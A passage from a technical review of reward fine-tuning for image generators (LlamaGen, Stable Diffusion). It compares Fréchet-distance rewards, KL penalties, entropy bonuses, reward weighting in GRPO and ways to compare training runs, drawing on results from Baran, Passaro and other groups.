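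FID, Inception Score, CLIPScore and precision improved in every row. Recall fell for LlamaGen-B with guidance and for XL without it, so the recipe does not always preserve mode coverage. XL's FID improved by only 0.14 with guidance.

VQGAN improved with the same training settings. Its FID fell from 21.90 to 15.47 when it sampled from all its codes, and from 16.42 to 13.04 when it sampled from only the 100 most likely ones. Recall changed by 0.01 in each case.

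The improvements were much larger without guidance. The fine-tuned LlamaGen-L reached an FID of 5.12 without guidance, close to the pretrained model's 4.64 with it. The fine-tuned B and XL models without guidance also had somewhat higher FIDs than their pretrained versions with it. A developer may accept that difference because generating without guidance takes only about half the computation per image.

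#### The choice of guidance scale

A different guidance scale can improve FID without fine-tuning. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* found that LlamaGen-L's FID was lowest at a scale of 2.0, but Baran and colleagues tested at 1.5.

*Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* reports an FID of 5.46 and an Inception Score of 193.61 for the pretrained LlamaGen-B at a guidance scale of 2.0. Both are better than the fine-tuned model's results at 1.5. The fine-tuned model has higher recall (0.54 compared with 0.45), so it covers more of the reference images.

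A copy of the project's documentation on the code-hosting site GitLink lists an FID of 3.80 for the pretrained LlamaGen-L at the same resolution. That is about the same as the fine-tuned model's 3.83, but the list does not give the guidance scale. Measuring how much fine-tuning adds would require testing both models at several guidance scales and comparing their best results.

Baran and colleagues continued LlamaGen-L's original training for 5,000 steps, and its FID fell only from 4.64 to 4.54, so more of the same training does not explain the improvement at 1.5.

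### What each reward does alone

Baran and colleagues trained LlamaGen-L on different combinations of the three rewards.

| Training reward | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 4.64 | 196.78 |
| CLIPScore | 6.00 | 217.54 |
| HPSv2 | 7.30 | 176.73 |
| CLIPScore + HPSv2 | 6.21 | 220.28 |
| Fréchet, KL weight 3.0 | 4.07 | 183.91 |
| Fréchet, no KL penalty | 3.97 | 188.08 |
| All three, KL weight 3.0 | 3.83 | 215.90 |

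The two sample-level rewards, CLIPScore and HPSv2, together raised the Inception Score but worsened FID. The Fréchet reward alone did the opposite. With all three rewards, the model kept most of the gain in Inception Score and had the lowest FID in the table.

Surprisingly, combining all three rewards gave a lower FID than using the Fréchet reward alone, which targets FID almost directly. CLIPScore and HPSv2 may have helped by making objects easier to recognize. However, the difference is small, and the table gives only one figure for each setting, with no estimate of variation between training runs.

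HPSv2, which is trained on human preferences, harmed FID more than CLIPScore did. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) reports a similar difference for a one-step text-to-image model, which had an FID of 24.15 on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Training on CLIP alone lowered the FID to 20.68, meaning the model's images moved closer to the photographs. Training on a single human-preference score raised it to 38.40 with HPS, 35.96 with PickScore and 33.62 with ImageReward.

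Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AR-GRPO*, had already trained LlamaGen with GRPO using only sample-level rewards. They combined CLIP, HPSv2, the image-quality network MANIQA and a vision-language model that judges realism. In all four of their experiments on ImageNet classes, recall fell and FID rose. For LlamaGen-B at 256 × 256 pixels, FID rose from 5.46 to 5.91 and recall fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The fine-tuned models also chose their codes less randomly, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as trading variety for image quality.

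### The Fréchet reward and the entropy bonus

For their main baseline, AR-GRPO, Baran and colleagues removed the Fréchet reward and the entropy bonus from their own recipe and kept its other settings, including the number of steps. They did not reproduce the original AR-GRPO training, which used different rewards, a KL weight of 0.1 and a guidance scale of 2.0.

The baseline reached an FID of 6.37, compared with 3.83 for the full recipe. Because it lacks two parts of the recipe, this difference does not measure the effect of the Fréchet reward alone. A run from the entropy experiments helps to separate the two:

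| LlamaGen-L | Fréchet reward | Entropy bonus | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | – | 4.64 | 196.78 |
| AR-GRPO baseline | No | No | 6.37 | 223.95 |
| All three rewards | Yes | No | 4.96 | 228.79 |
| Full recipe | Yes | Yes | 3.83 | 215.90 |

These runs appear comparable because the appendix gives one set of training settings for all experiments, except where a particular experiment changes them.

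Adding the Fréchet reward lowered FID by 1.41, which reversed most of the increase from CLIPScore and HPSv2 but still left FID worse than before fine-tuning. Adding the entropy bonus as well lowered FID by another 1.13, making it better than before fine-tuning.

The size of each effect depends on the order in which the parts are added. A run with the entropy bonus but no Fréchet reward would show this, and Baran and colleagues may have done one. Their separate experiment with CLIPScore and HPSv2 gave an FID of 6.21. They say they left out the Fréchet reward, but they don't mention leaving out the bonus. If they kept the bonus, it lowered FID by only 0.16 on its own, and the Fréchet reward lowered it by 2.38. If they left it out, the runs that gave 6.21 and 6.37 had essentially the same settings, and differences of about 0.16 can arise by chance.

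A much weaker bonus, with a coefficient of 0.0004, had little effect and gave an FID of 4.89. Keeping the coefficient at 0.002, or changing it on a fixed schedule, gave a recall of 0.61, compared with 0.63 for the adaptive version. The adaptive version had a lower Inception Score, at 215.90 compared with about 226.

#### Simplifying the Fréchet distance

Baran and colleagues also tested whether the diagonal Fréchet distance does worse than the full one. With the Inception features compressed to 128, training with the full distance gave an FID of 4.13, and the diagonal distance gave 4.30. The diagonal distance with all 2,048 features did better than both, at 3.83, so in this experiment keeping more features helped more than including their correlations.

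### How much the KL penalty contributes

With all three rewards, weakening the KL penalty made FID much worse:

| KL weight | FID | Change in FID from pretrained | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.83 | −0.81 | 215.90 |
| 2.0 | 4.86 | +0.22 | 237.52 |
| 1.0 | 5.83 | +1.19 | 273.69 |
| None | 10.14 | +5.50 | 342.91 |

At a weight of 2.0, the model's FID was already worse than the pretrained model's 4.64. Without the KL penalty, FID was far worse than the AR-GRPO baseline's 6.37, even though that baseline had no Fréchet reward. At the weights Baran and colleagues used, the KL penalty did more than the Fréchet reward to keep the generated images close to the reference.

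Training on the Fréchet reward alone did not require the penalty, giving an FID of 3.97 without it and 4.07 with it. The damage in the last row of the table therefore comes from adding CLIPScore and HPSv2, which together outweighed the Fréchet reward once the penalty was gone. A larger weight on the Fréchet reward might have changed this, but the experiments kept it at 1.0. They also did not test a KL weight above 3.0, which might have lowered FID further.

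The run without the penalty had by far the highest Inception Score but also the worst FID. The Inception Score cannot detect a loss of variety within a class, and Baran and colleagues do not report recall for this run, so the results do not show how much of the increase in FID came from lost variety and how much from artefacts.

#### Adding a harmful reward

Baran and colleagues also tried adding MANIQA to the other rewards. The result was worse than the pretrained model on three of the four measures:

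| LlamaGen-L | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.64 | 196.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Full recipe with MANIQA | 6.43 | 175.34 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| AR-GRPO baseline with MANIQA | 9.34 | 147.30 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The Fréchet reward and entropy bonus limited the damage but did not prevent it. Recall stayed about the same while precision fell, so the main problem was probably unrealistic images rather than lost variety. A developer who adds a new preference score to this recipe cannot rely on the Fréchet reward to correct that score's errors.

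### Training and testing on the same features

Most of the measures in the main results overlap with the training reward. The model trains on a simplified FID, so a lower FID is expected. The Inception Score, precision and recall use the same Inception network as FID, and CLIPScore is part of the reward. The model could improve on all five without its images looking equally better to people.

*VA-π* fine-tunes LlamaGen without Inception features, by rewarding it for codes from which the decoder can accurately reconstruct a real image. Baran and colleagues tested it on LlamaGen-XL with guidance and measured an FID of 6.62, compared with 3.82 for their own recipe. Their recipe also had higher recall, while VA-π had a higher Inception Score and precision. Some of their recipe's advantage in FID and recall may come from training on Inception features, which both measures use.

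The comparison without guidance may also use a figure from the wrong model. Baran and colleagues list an FID of 7.65 for VA-π on LlamaGen-XL, but the abstract of *VA-π* reports the same FID for the larger LlamaGen-XXL. The Inception Scores differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but anyone citing the comparison should check which model the figure belongs to.

#### Measuring with CLIP features

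Baran and colleagues repeated their FID, precision and recall measurements with CLIP features. The table compares the two versions of recall.

| Model | Guidance scale | FID with CLIP features | Recall, Inception | Recall, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-B | 1.5 | 6.00 → 5.12 | 0.61 → 0.54 | 0.26 → 0.22 |
| LlamaGen-L | 1.5 | 4.16 → 3.80 | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| LlamaGen-XL | 1.5 | 3.55 → 3.07 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.49 |
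| LlamaGen-B | Off | 9.08 → 5.12 | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.28 → 0.23 |
| LlamaGen-L | Off | 5.99 → 3.81 | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| LlamaGen-XL | Off | 5.86 → 3.39 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.45 → 0.45 |

The distance fell in every case, so the improvement extends beyond Inception features. Recall is less consistent. Without guidance, LlamaGen-L's recall rose from 0.48 to 0.63 with Inception features but did not change with CLIP features, and LlamaGen-B's recall rose with one network and fell with the other. The large gains in coverage without guidance may therefore depend on the choice of features. LlamaGen-B's loss of coverage with guidance is better supported, because it appears with both networks.

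CLIP is not a fully independent check either, because two of the three rewards, CLIPScore and HPSv2, are based on it. DINOv2 features would have been more independent.

#### Variety within each class

Because the Fréchet reward pools all the classes, it could miss a collapse within each one. To check, Baran and colleagues had LlamaGen-L generate eight images per class and measured how much the images in each class differed with DreamSim and LPIPS, two networks not used in training.

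The average DreamSim distance was 0.53 for both the pretrained model and the full recipe, and 0.49 for the AR-GRPO baseline. The LPIPS difference was smaller, at 0.73 for the first two models and 0.72 for the baseline. This is good evidence that the full recipe avoided the loss of variety that CLIPScore and HPSv2 caused. It does not show whether the Fréchet reward or the entropy bonus prevented that loss, because the baseline had neither. These measurements also cover only LlamaGen-L with guidance, not the two cases in which Inception recall fell.

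### What people preferred

Baran and colleagues also asked people to compare images from the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of LlamaGen-L. In one task, participants chose the more realistic of two images, and in the other, the one that better matched five real photographs from ImageNet. They could also declare a tie.

| Guidance | Task | Fine-tuned preferred | Tie | Pretrained preferred | Fine-tuned share without ties | p-value |
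|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Realism | 117 | 41 | 102 | 53.4% | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | Match with photographs | 135 | 31 | 94 | 59.0% | 0.008 |
| Off | Realism | 318 | 103 | 149 | 68.1% | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Off | Match with photographs | 291 | 96 | 183 | 61.4% | below 10⁻⁶ |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if people had no preference between the two models. With guidance, chance alone could easily produce the result for realism. The 95% confidence interval for the fine-tuned model's share is about 47% to 60%, so the study is compatible with either no improvement in realism or a moderate one.

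People preferred the fine-tuned images for their match with real photographs, and without guidance the preference was clear in both tasks. The p-values assume independent judgments, so the true uncertainty is larger if each participant judged many pairs. This would hardly matter for the two results without guidance.

The comparison without guidance uses a pretrained model that performs poorly in that setting. Comparing the fine-tuned model without guidance to the pretrained model with guidance would be more useful to developers deciding whether to switch guidance off, but the study did not include this comparison.

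The study also did not include the AR-GRPO baseline. A model trained on CLIPScore and HPSv2 alone might have won a similar share of the comparisons, so the votes support the recipe as a whole but not the Fréchet reward in particular. Participants judged one pair of images at a time, so they could not tell whether a model kept producing similar pictures.

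## Setting the weights

Equal weights, such as the 1.0 that Baran and colleagues gave each of their three rewards, do not guarantee equal influence. In GRPO, a term's influence is its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its rewards within the group, so a term that gives every sample in the group the same reward has no effect, whatever its weight.

### Equal weights in the four-sample batch

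The four-sample batch from earlier had the features 2, 2, 2 and −2 and needed more low values. Its leave-one-out Fréchet rewards were −0.31 for each 2 and +3.46 for the −2. Suppose a preference model ranks the samples the other way, scoring each 2 at 0.9 and the −2 at 0.5.

With a weight of 1 on both terms, each 2 gets a total of 0.59 and the −2 gets 3.96. The standard deviation is 0.17 for the preference scores and 1.63 for the Fréchet rewards, so the Fréchet term has more than nine times the influence. After normalization, the advantages are −0.58 for each 2 and +1.73 for the −2, exactly as they would be without the preference score. Training therefore makes the −2 more likely, even though it has the lowest preference score.

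The two terms balance when the distribution weight is 0.4/3.77, or about 0.106. All four samples then have a total of about 0.87, and the model learns nothing from their rewards. Only the KL penalty still acts on the model, pulling it back towards its pretrained version.

This balance point depends heavily on how the developer calculates the distribution reward:

| Distribution reward | Gap between the −2 and a 2 | Weight that balances the terms |
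|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out Fréchet, batch of 4 | 3.77 | 0.106 |
| The same, with a moving average that matched the reference | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Leave-one-out Fréchet, batch of 400 in the same proportions | 0.0116 | 34 |
| First variation, Fréchet | 4.62 | 0.087 |
| First variation, MMD with b = 1 | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| First variation, DreamSim | 1.33 | 0.30 |

Copying a weight of 0.106 from a batch of 4 to a batch of 400 would leave the Fréchet term with almost no effect. If the model's earlier outputs were all −2, no positive weight balances the terms, because both then favour the 2s.

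Preference scores differ in scale too. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a text-to-image model on four scores: CLIP's, HPS, and two called ICT and HP. For three prompts with 50 images each, the standard deviation was 0.06 to 0.09 for ICT and 0.0005 to 0.0009 for HP. If a developer used both in GRPO with equal weights, ICT would have at least 100 times the influence of HP.

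These spreads can also change during training. For one prompt, the standard deviation of CLIP's score fell from 0.043 at step 100 to 0.023 at step 500. With a fixed weight, CLIP's score would have had about half as much influence by step 500.

The rule does not apply to methods that use the gradient of the score, where each score's influence depends on how strongly its gradient acts on the generator. When Ba and colleagues gave all four scores equal weights in such a method, the trained model beat the original on HPS for 83% of images but on ICT for only 51%, although ICT varied far more between images.

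### Adding the terms before or after normalization

The usual GRPO code adds the rewards and then normalizes the total. Passaro and colleagues instead normalize the main reward first and then add the distribution reward, centred but not rescaled:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\sigma_r} + \lambda\,\bigl(d_i - \text{mean}(d)\bigr)$$

Here $r_i$ is the main reward, $d_i$ is the distribution reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of $d_i$. The table compares the two orders for the four samples, with $\sigma_r$ calculated from this batch.

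| Distribution weight | Add, then normalize: each 2 | Add, then normalize: the −2 | Normalize, then add: each 2 | Normalize, then add: the −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0.1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.48 | −1.45 |
| 0.2 | −0.58 | +1.73 | +0.39 | −1.17 |
| 0.61 | −0.58 | +1.73 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.37 | +1.10 |

If the terms are added before normalization, the preference score determines the whole update in this batch until the weight passes 0.106, after which the Fréchet reward does. This happens because normalization enlarges even a tiny remaining difference to full size. The change is more gradual in a batch with more than two kinds of sample, but the update still keeps its full size when the two terms nearly cancel.

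If the Fréchet reward is added after the preference score is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the update shrinks as the two terms approach balance, then grows in the opposite direction. The balance point also moves to about 0.61, because the weight is now relative to the scaled score.

Passaro and colleagues say that the two orders differ only in the scale of $\lambda$. This is true if the code divides by the standard deviation of the main reward in both cases. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, so the size of the update also differs.

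Their $\sigma_r$ covers all 1,152 images in a training step (48 prompts with 24 images each). If the images for one prompt have almost identical scores, their main advantages stay small, and the distribution term has more influence on that prompt. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation would enlarge those small differences.

#### Normalizing each term separately

A third option is to standardize both terms and then add them. The preference score gives each 2 an advantage of +0.58 and the −2 an advantage of −1.73, while the Fréchet reward gives them −0.58 and +1.73. With equal weights, these advantages cancel exactly.

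This happens because the terms rank the samples in exactly opposite order. Suppose the three 2s had preference scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 instead. The totals would be +0.27, −0.01 and −0.29 for the 2s and +0.03 for the −2. The model would learn to prefer the best 2 to the worst and leave the share of −2s almost unchanged, which is sensible when preference and coverage conflict.

Normalizing each term separately prevents any term from dominating just because its numbers are larger. DRIFT, a 2026 method described by Passaro and colleagues, rewards each image for its average distance from the others in its group, clips that reward and standardizes it separately.

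The disadvantage of standardizing is that the distribution term never fades. As the model approaches the reference, the true differences between the samples' distribution rewards shrink, so more of the remaining variation is noise. Standardizing scales this noise up to the size of a real signal. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation, measured once near the start of training, also puts the terms on a common scale but lets the distribution term weaken when there is little left to correct.

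### A procedure for choosing the weights

1. Generate a few dozen groups, calculate every reward term and record its standard deviation within each group. If the distribution reward uses a moving average, let the average settle first.
2. Divide each term by its typical standard deviation and keep these divisors fixed. A distribution weight of 0.1 then gives the distribution term a tenth of the preference score's influence.
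3. Train without the distribution term at several KL weights. Find the largest weight at which every random seed still reaches the required reward.
4. Add the distribution term at several weights, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Repeat this at the next lower KL weight, because a term that pulls the model towards its pretrained outputs acts as an extra penalty.
5. Keep the runs that no other run beats on both reward and mode coverage.

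With three random seeds, step 4 takes 24 training runs. Developers with less computing power can start with one seed and repeat only the promising settings.

The last step might look like this, with invented results:

| Distribution weight | Preference score | Recall | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Drop: 0.03 has the same score and higher recall |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.46 | Keep |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.52 | Keep |
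| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Drop: 0.1 is better on both |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.58 | Keep |

The three remaining runs form the Pareto frontier, so switching from one to another improves one measure but worsens the other. The choice among them depends on the product, since a tool that shows four images per prompt needs more variety than one that shows a single image.

Differences smaller than the variation between seeds should count as ties. Recall should be measured with features that were not used in training, and the reward also needs an independent check. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ReFL, which uses the gradient of the score, reached an ImageReward score of 1.290 on one set of user prompts, compared with 0.845 for their own reinforcement learning method. But people ranked the reinforcement learning method first of five methods and ReFL fourth.

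### How published recipes chose their weights

#### The KL weight

Passaro and colleagues chose the KL weight $\beta$ much as in step 3. They first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, an existing method that uses a KL penalty but no distribution term. For GenEval, they tried values from 1 to 4, and only $\beta = 2$ reached a score of 0.96 with all three seeds. For text rendering, they tried values from 2 to 6, and 5 was the largest that reached 0.96 with every seed.

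They kept $\beta = 2$ for all three distribution terms on GenEval. On text rendering, they kept $\beta = 5$ for DreamSim diversity but lowered it to 4 for MMD and the Fréchet distance because some seeds missed the target at 5.

Values outside this range caused different problems. On GenEval, drift varied 3 to 10 times as much between seeds at $\beta = 1$ as it did at $\beta = 2$ or $3$. At $\beta = 4$, every run peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then got worse, so a stronger penalty does not always make training more stable. On text rendering, a run at $\beta = 1$ collapsed after its peak, while runs at $\beta = 8$ and $12$ stayed stable but peaked at only 0.950 and 0.923.

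These values suit only this training method. RAM multiplies each advantage by 100 before weighing it against the KL penalty, so its $\beta$ of 2 is not comparable to the 3.0 that Baran and colleagues used.

#### The distribution weight

Passaro and colleagues used these settings for the distribution terms:

| Distribution term | Setting | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | λ | 0.55 | 1.5 |
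| Fréchet distance | Share of the advantage's spread | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DreamSim diversity | λ | 3 | 4 |

The values of $\lambda$ for MMD and DreamSim do not show which term has more influence, because MMD uses distances between latents, while DreamSim distances are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The MMD weight also nearly tripled between the two tasks, although the model and the formula stayed the same.

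The Fréchet setting is easier to interpret because it states the intended influence directly. The reward combines features from three networks, and its weight comes from a calibration:

1. For each network, split the reference images into two halves and measure the Fréchet distance between them. This distance comes only from chance, and dividing by it expresses every later distance as a multiple of that network's noise.
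2. Run training with the Fréchet reward switched off but recorded. Between steps 20 and 30, measure the spread of each network's reward relative to the spread of the main advantage.
3. Weight the networks so that their spreads are equal, and measure the spread of the combined reward.
4. Divide the desired share by that spread to get $\lambda$.

Suppose the relative spreads are 0.5, 1 and 4, with an average of 1.83. The networks get weights of 3.67, 1.83 and 0.46, which bring each spread to 1.83. If the three rewards are uncorrelated, their sum has a spread of 3.18, and a share of 0.07 requires $\lambda = 0.022$. If they rise and fall together, the spread is 5.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.013. Calibration therefore requires measuring the combined reward as well as the three separate ones.

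A 7% share may have more effect than its size suggests, because much of the difference between individual images' rewards may be chance, which averages out over many groups, while a steady push towards more variety adds up. The share is 7% only at calibration and changes as training continues.

Passaro and colleagues swept $\beta$, but they report only one setting for each distribution term on each task. They acknowledge that $\lambda$ needs tuning together with $\beta$. Baran and colleagues varied the KL weight and the entropy bonus but not the reward weights. Neither paper shows how reward and variety change with the distribution weight, so better values may exist for both methods.

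### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer who knows how much change is acceptable can set a limit on the distance and let the program find the weight:

$$\text{maximize} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(x)] \quad \text{while} \quad D(p_\theta, p_{\text{ref}}) \le d$$

The program starts with some weight $\lambda$, called a multiplier, and updates it regularly:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(D - d)\bigr)$$

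The weight rises while the distance $D$ exceeds the limit $d$ and falls when $D$ is below $d$. The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight changes.

In the lighthouse example, the pretrained model made 50% photographs, 30% paintings and 20% sketches, with preference scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. If two images have a similarity of 1 when they are the same kind and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared changes in these shares. With the squared MMD limited to 0.02 and no KL penalty, the best model makes about 59% photographs, 31% paintings and 9% sketches, which raises the average preference score from 0.84 to 0.89.

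The multiplier that gives this result is 1.26. With $\eta = 10$ and a starting value of $\lambda = 1$, the first three updates give 1.12, 1.17 and 1.20, assuming the model fully adapts each time. A developer who sets a limit does not need to match the scales of the two terms. If all preference scores were multiplied by 10, the right multiplier would become 12.6, but the limit would stay at 0.02.

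In theory, a limit can't produce better models than a fixed weight can. MMD and the full Fréchet distance are convex, so a mixture of two distributions is never further from the reference than the average of their distances. For such measures, the best model under a given limit is also the best model for some fixed weight. A limit is useful in practice because the program finds this weight and adjusts it during training.

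The limit on the Fréchet distance has to be achievable. Even a perfect model has an estimated distance above zero, and if the limit is below that value, the multiplier keeps growing until the distribution term overwhelms the preference score. The distance between two halves of the reference set gives a useful minimum for the limit, provided it uses the same number of images as the estimate during training. With a slow moving average, the multiplier also keeps rising for a while after the model has improved.

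Baran and colleagues adapt their entropy bonus in a similar way but keep the weight of the Fréchet reward fixed.

### Pareto methods

Step 5 of the procedure compares finished runs. Ba and colleagues apply the same idea to individual images during training. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This comparison needs no weights, and multiplying a score by 10 does not change the result.

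Before training, they generate 50 images for each prompt and keep the scores of those that no other image dominates. During training, they use optimal transport to match the scores of new images that fall short of this frontier with scores on it. The matching minimizes the total squared distance between scores, so scale matters again. Training then changes the generator to reduce this distance.

Ordinary training causes reward hacking because it has no stopping point. The frontier supplies one for each prompt, based on what the pretrained model can achieve. Ba and colleagues argue instead that ordinary training causes reward hacking by pushing every prompt towards the same high target, which some prompts can reach only with artefacts. But the target is a constant in their formula for ordinary training, so changing it does not affect the gradient.

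A vision-language model also inspects sample images every 100 steps. When it detects signs of reward hacking, the program drops the score responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In the main experiment, the program dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. Training later continued with only the ICT and HP scores, using better images from the current model as targets.

The table shows how often images from each fine-tuned model improved on those from the original model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

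| Training method | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four scores | Worse on all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sums, four different ratios | 26.2–29.5% | 12.4–13.4% | 2.6–3.7% |
| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Ten people also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the Pareto-guided model to one of the weighted sums 79.6% of the time and to the model trained on HP alone 61.3% of the time.

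Part of this advantage probably comes from dropping the two weaker scores. Without the inspections and the final stage, only 7.4% of images improved on all four scores, and adding the inspections doubled this to 14.9%. Every weighted sum kept all four scores throughout training, so a weighted sum of ICT and HP alone would have been a fairer comparison.

All four scores rate single images, so none measures variety. A leave-one-out reward could be added as a fifth score, but it depends on what else the model produces. A −2 that received a high reward before training could receive a negative one after the model had produced many more −2s, and the stored frontier would then be out of date.

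Ba and colleagues also point out that searching for weights takes a lot of compute when there are many scores. Trying five values for each of four weights takes 625 runs. A developer who combines one preference score with one distribution term only has to choose the relative weight of the two and the KL weight, so a direct search is still practical.

### Training on several objectives in turn

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, on a reward for including all the requested objects, and on a distribution-level reward for variety in skin tone. They used separate prompts and updates for each reward rather than adding the rewards together. In every round, they updated the model once on each reward, then once on its original training loss with real images and captions to limit over-optimization.

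For the skin-tone reward, a classifier sorts the people in a small batch of images into categories. The reward is the negative distance between the categories' shares and equal shares:

$$r = -\sqrt{\sum_{a}\left(\text{share}_a - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2}$$

With four categories, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a reward of −0.52, and shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% give −0.17. All images in the small batch receive the same reward, so it reflects each image's contribution only roughly, as with Li and colleagues' subsets.

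Because each objective has its own update and its own normalization, the scales of the rewards do not matter. A developer can balance the objectives by adjusting how many updates each one gets. Using separate prompts for each objective also helps, since a reward for skin tone does not apply to pictures without people.

The objectives can still work against each other. In the four-sample batch, an update on the preference score would make the −2 less likely, and the next update, on the Fréchet reward, would make it more likely again by about the same amount. Alternating the updates would therefore be close to adding two separately normalized terms, but with more movement back and forth. Bai and colleagues do something similar, choosing at random between the Vendi score and an aesthetic score at each step.

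Zhang and colleagues report that people preferred their fine-tuned model's images to the original model's 80.3% of the time, and that composition and diversity also improved. Diversity here means a more even spread over chosen categories such as skin tone, so a model could earn a high diversity reward even if all its images had the same pose, background and style.

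## Comparing runs at equal reward

After training runs with different weights or reward terms, a developer has to decide which run worked best. The simplest method is to compare the final checkpoints, the models saved at the end of each run, but this favours methods that learn slowly. Reward hacking and loss of variety usually get worse as training continues, so a run that has gained less reward also tends to show less of both.

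Suppose two methods lose the same amount of variety for each gain in reward, but one learns half as fast. These figures are invented:

| Training step | Fast method: reward | Fast method: diversity | Slow method: reward | Slow method: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The fast method had the same reward and diversity at step 100 as the slow method had at step 200, so a developer could have got an equivalent model by stopping the fast run at step 100. The slow method looks safer when both are compared at step 200, because its diversity is 0.21 and the fast method's has fallen to 0.17.

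The comparison of D2-Align with two much longer GRPO runs had this weakness. Giving every method the same number of steps or the same computing time would not fix it, because some methods would still learn faster than others.

### The first checkpoint to reach a target

Passaro and colleagues compare runs at the same reward. They set a target reward, test each run every 10 steps and keep the first checkpoint that reaches the target. They train each setting with three random seeds and count it as successful only if all three runs reach the target.

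They then plot the drift and diversity of these checkpoints. Increasing the KL weight moves the baseline along a curve, until the penalty is strong enough to stop some seeds from reaching the target reward. A distribution-level term is worth adding if it gives lower drift or higher diversity than any point on that curve.

Chance can affect which checkpoint is the first to reach the target score. The GenEval test set has 2,212 prompts. If each gave one pass-or-fail result, a model with a true success rate of 0.96 would typically score about 0.004 too high or too low. A run evaluated every 10 steps can therefore reach the target slightly early because of one lucky evaluation.

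A run may also have no checkpoint at the target reward. RSM, one of the other methods in the comparison, jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between two consecutive checkpoints, so Passaro and colleagues evaluated it at 0.94 rather than at the target of 0.95.

### What a second preference score can detect

A developer might hope to detect reward hacking with a preference model that played no part in training. Passaro and colleagues tried this with ImageReward during a run that trained only on GenEval:

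| Training step | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.302 |
| 30 | 1.12 | 0.179 |
| 120 onwards | 1.19–1.23 | 0.155–0.168 |

ImageReward scores each image separately, so it kept rising while the model lost about half its diversity.

Training on more preference scores does not solve the problem of low diversity either. One version of DiffusionNFT, another fine-tuning method, was trained on PickScore and similar scores as well as GenEval. Its ImageReward score was 1.48, far above the pretrained model's 0.84, but its diversity was only 0.102, compared with 0.109 for the version trained on GenEval alone.

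A second score can still reveal damage to individual images. Among the text-rendering runs that reached the target, the one with the weakest KL penalty lowered ImageReward from 1.00 to 0.55. Reporting such a score alongside diversity makes sense because each can reveal faults that the other does not.

### Earlier comparisons of reward and variety

#### Choosing a checkpoint by FID

Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) used FID to choose which checkpoint of each run to compare in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*. Their method, LaSRO, fine-tunes generators that need only one or two denoising steps. It trains a network to imitate a reward and uses that network's gradient to improve the generator.

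The LaSRO paper plots ImageReward over training and picks each run's best checkpoint by its FID against the images in MJHQ-30K, a collection balanced across ten categories. The original two-step model scored 0.781 on ImageReward. At their selected checkpoints, three other fine-tuning methods scored 0.821 to 0.836, and LaSRO scored 0.998.

This prevents a method from ranking higher just because its run continued long after the images had deteriorated. But the best FID can differ from run to run, so a method with a higher reward may have a worse FID. Passaro and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by comparing drift and diversity at a fixed reward.

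#### Plotting a curve for each method

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, plotted reward against several measures of variety. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2 with DRaFT, which uses the gradient of the score. They then compared three ways to keep a model close to its pretrained version:

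- **KL penalty:** they trained with eight strengths from 0.1 to 50. Each strength needed its own run, which took 32 GPU hours.
- **LoRA scaling:** LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Multiplying the additional weights by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the effect of fine-tuning.
- **Annealed importance guidance (AIG):** their own method combines the predictions of the pretrained and fine-tuned models at every denoising step.

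If $f_{\text{base}}$ is the pretrained model's prediction and $f_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model's, AIG uses:

$$\gamma(t)\, f_{\text{base}} + \bigl(1-\gamma(t)\bigr) f_\theta$$

The weight $\gamma(t)$ is 1 at the start, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. Jena and colleagues found that early steps determine what kind of image the model makes, while later steps add fine detail. AIG therefore keeps the pretrained model's variety in the early steps and uses the fine-tuned model to improve the image in the later ones.

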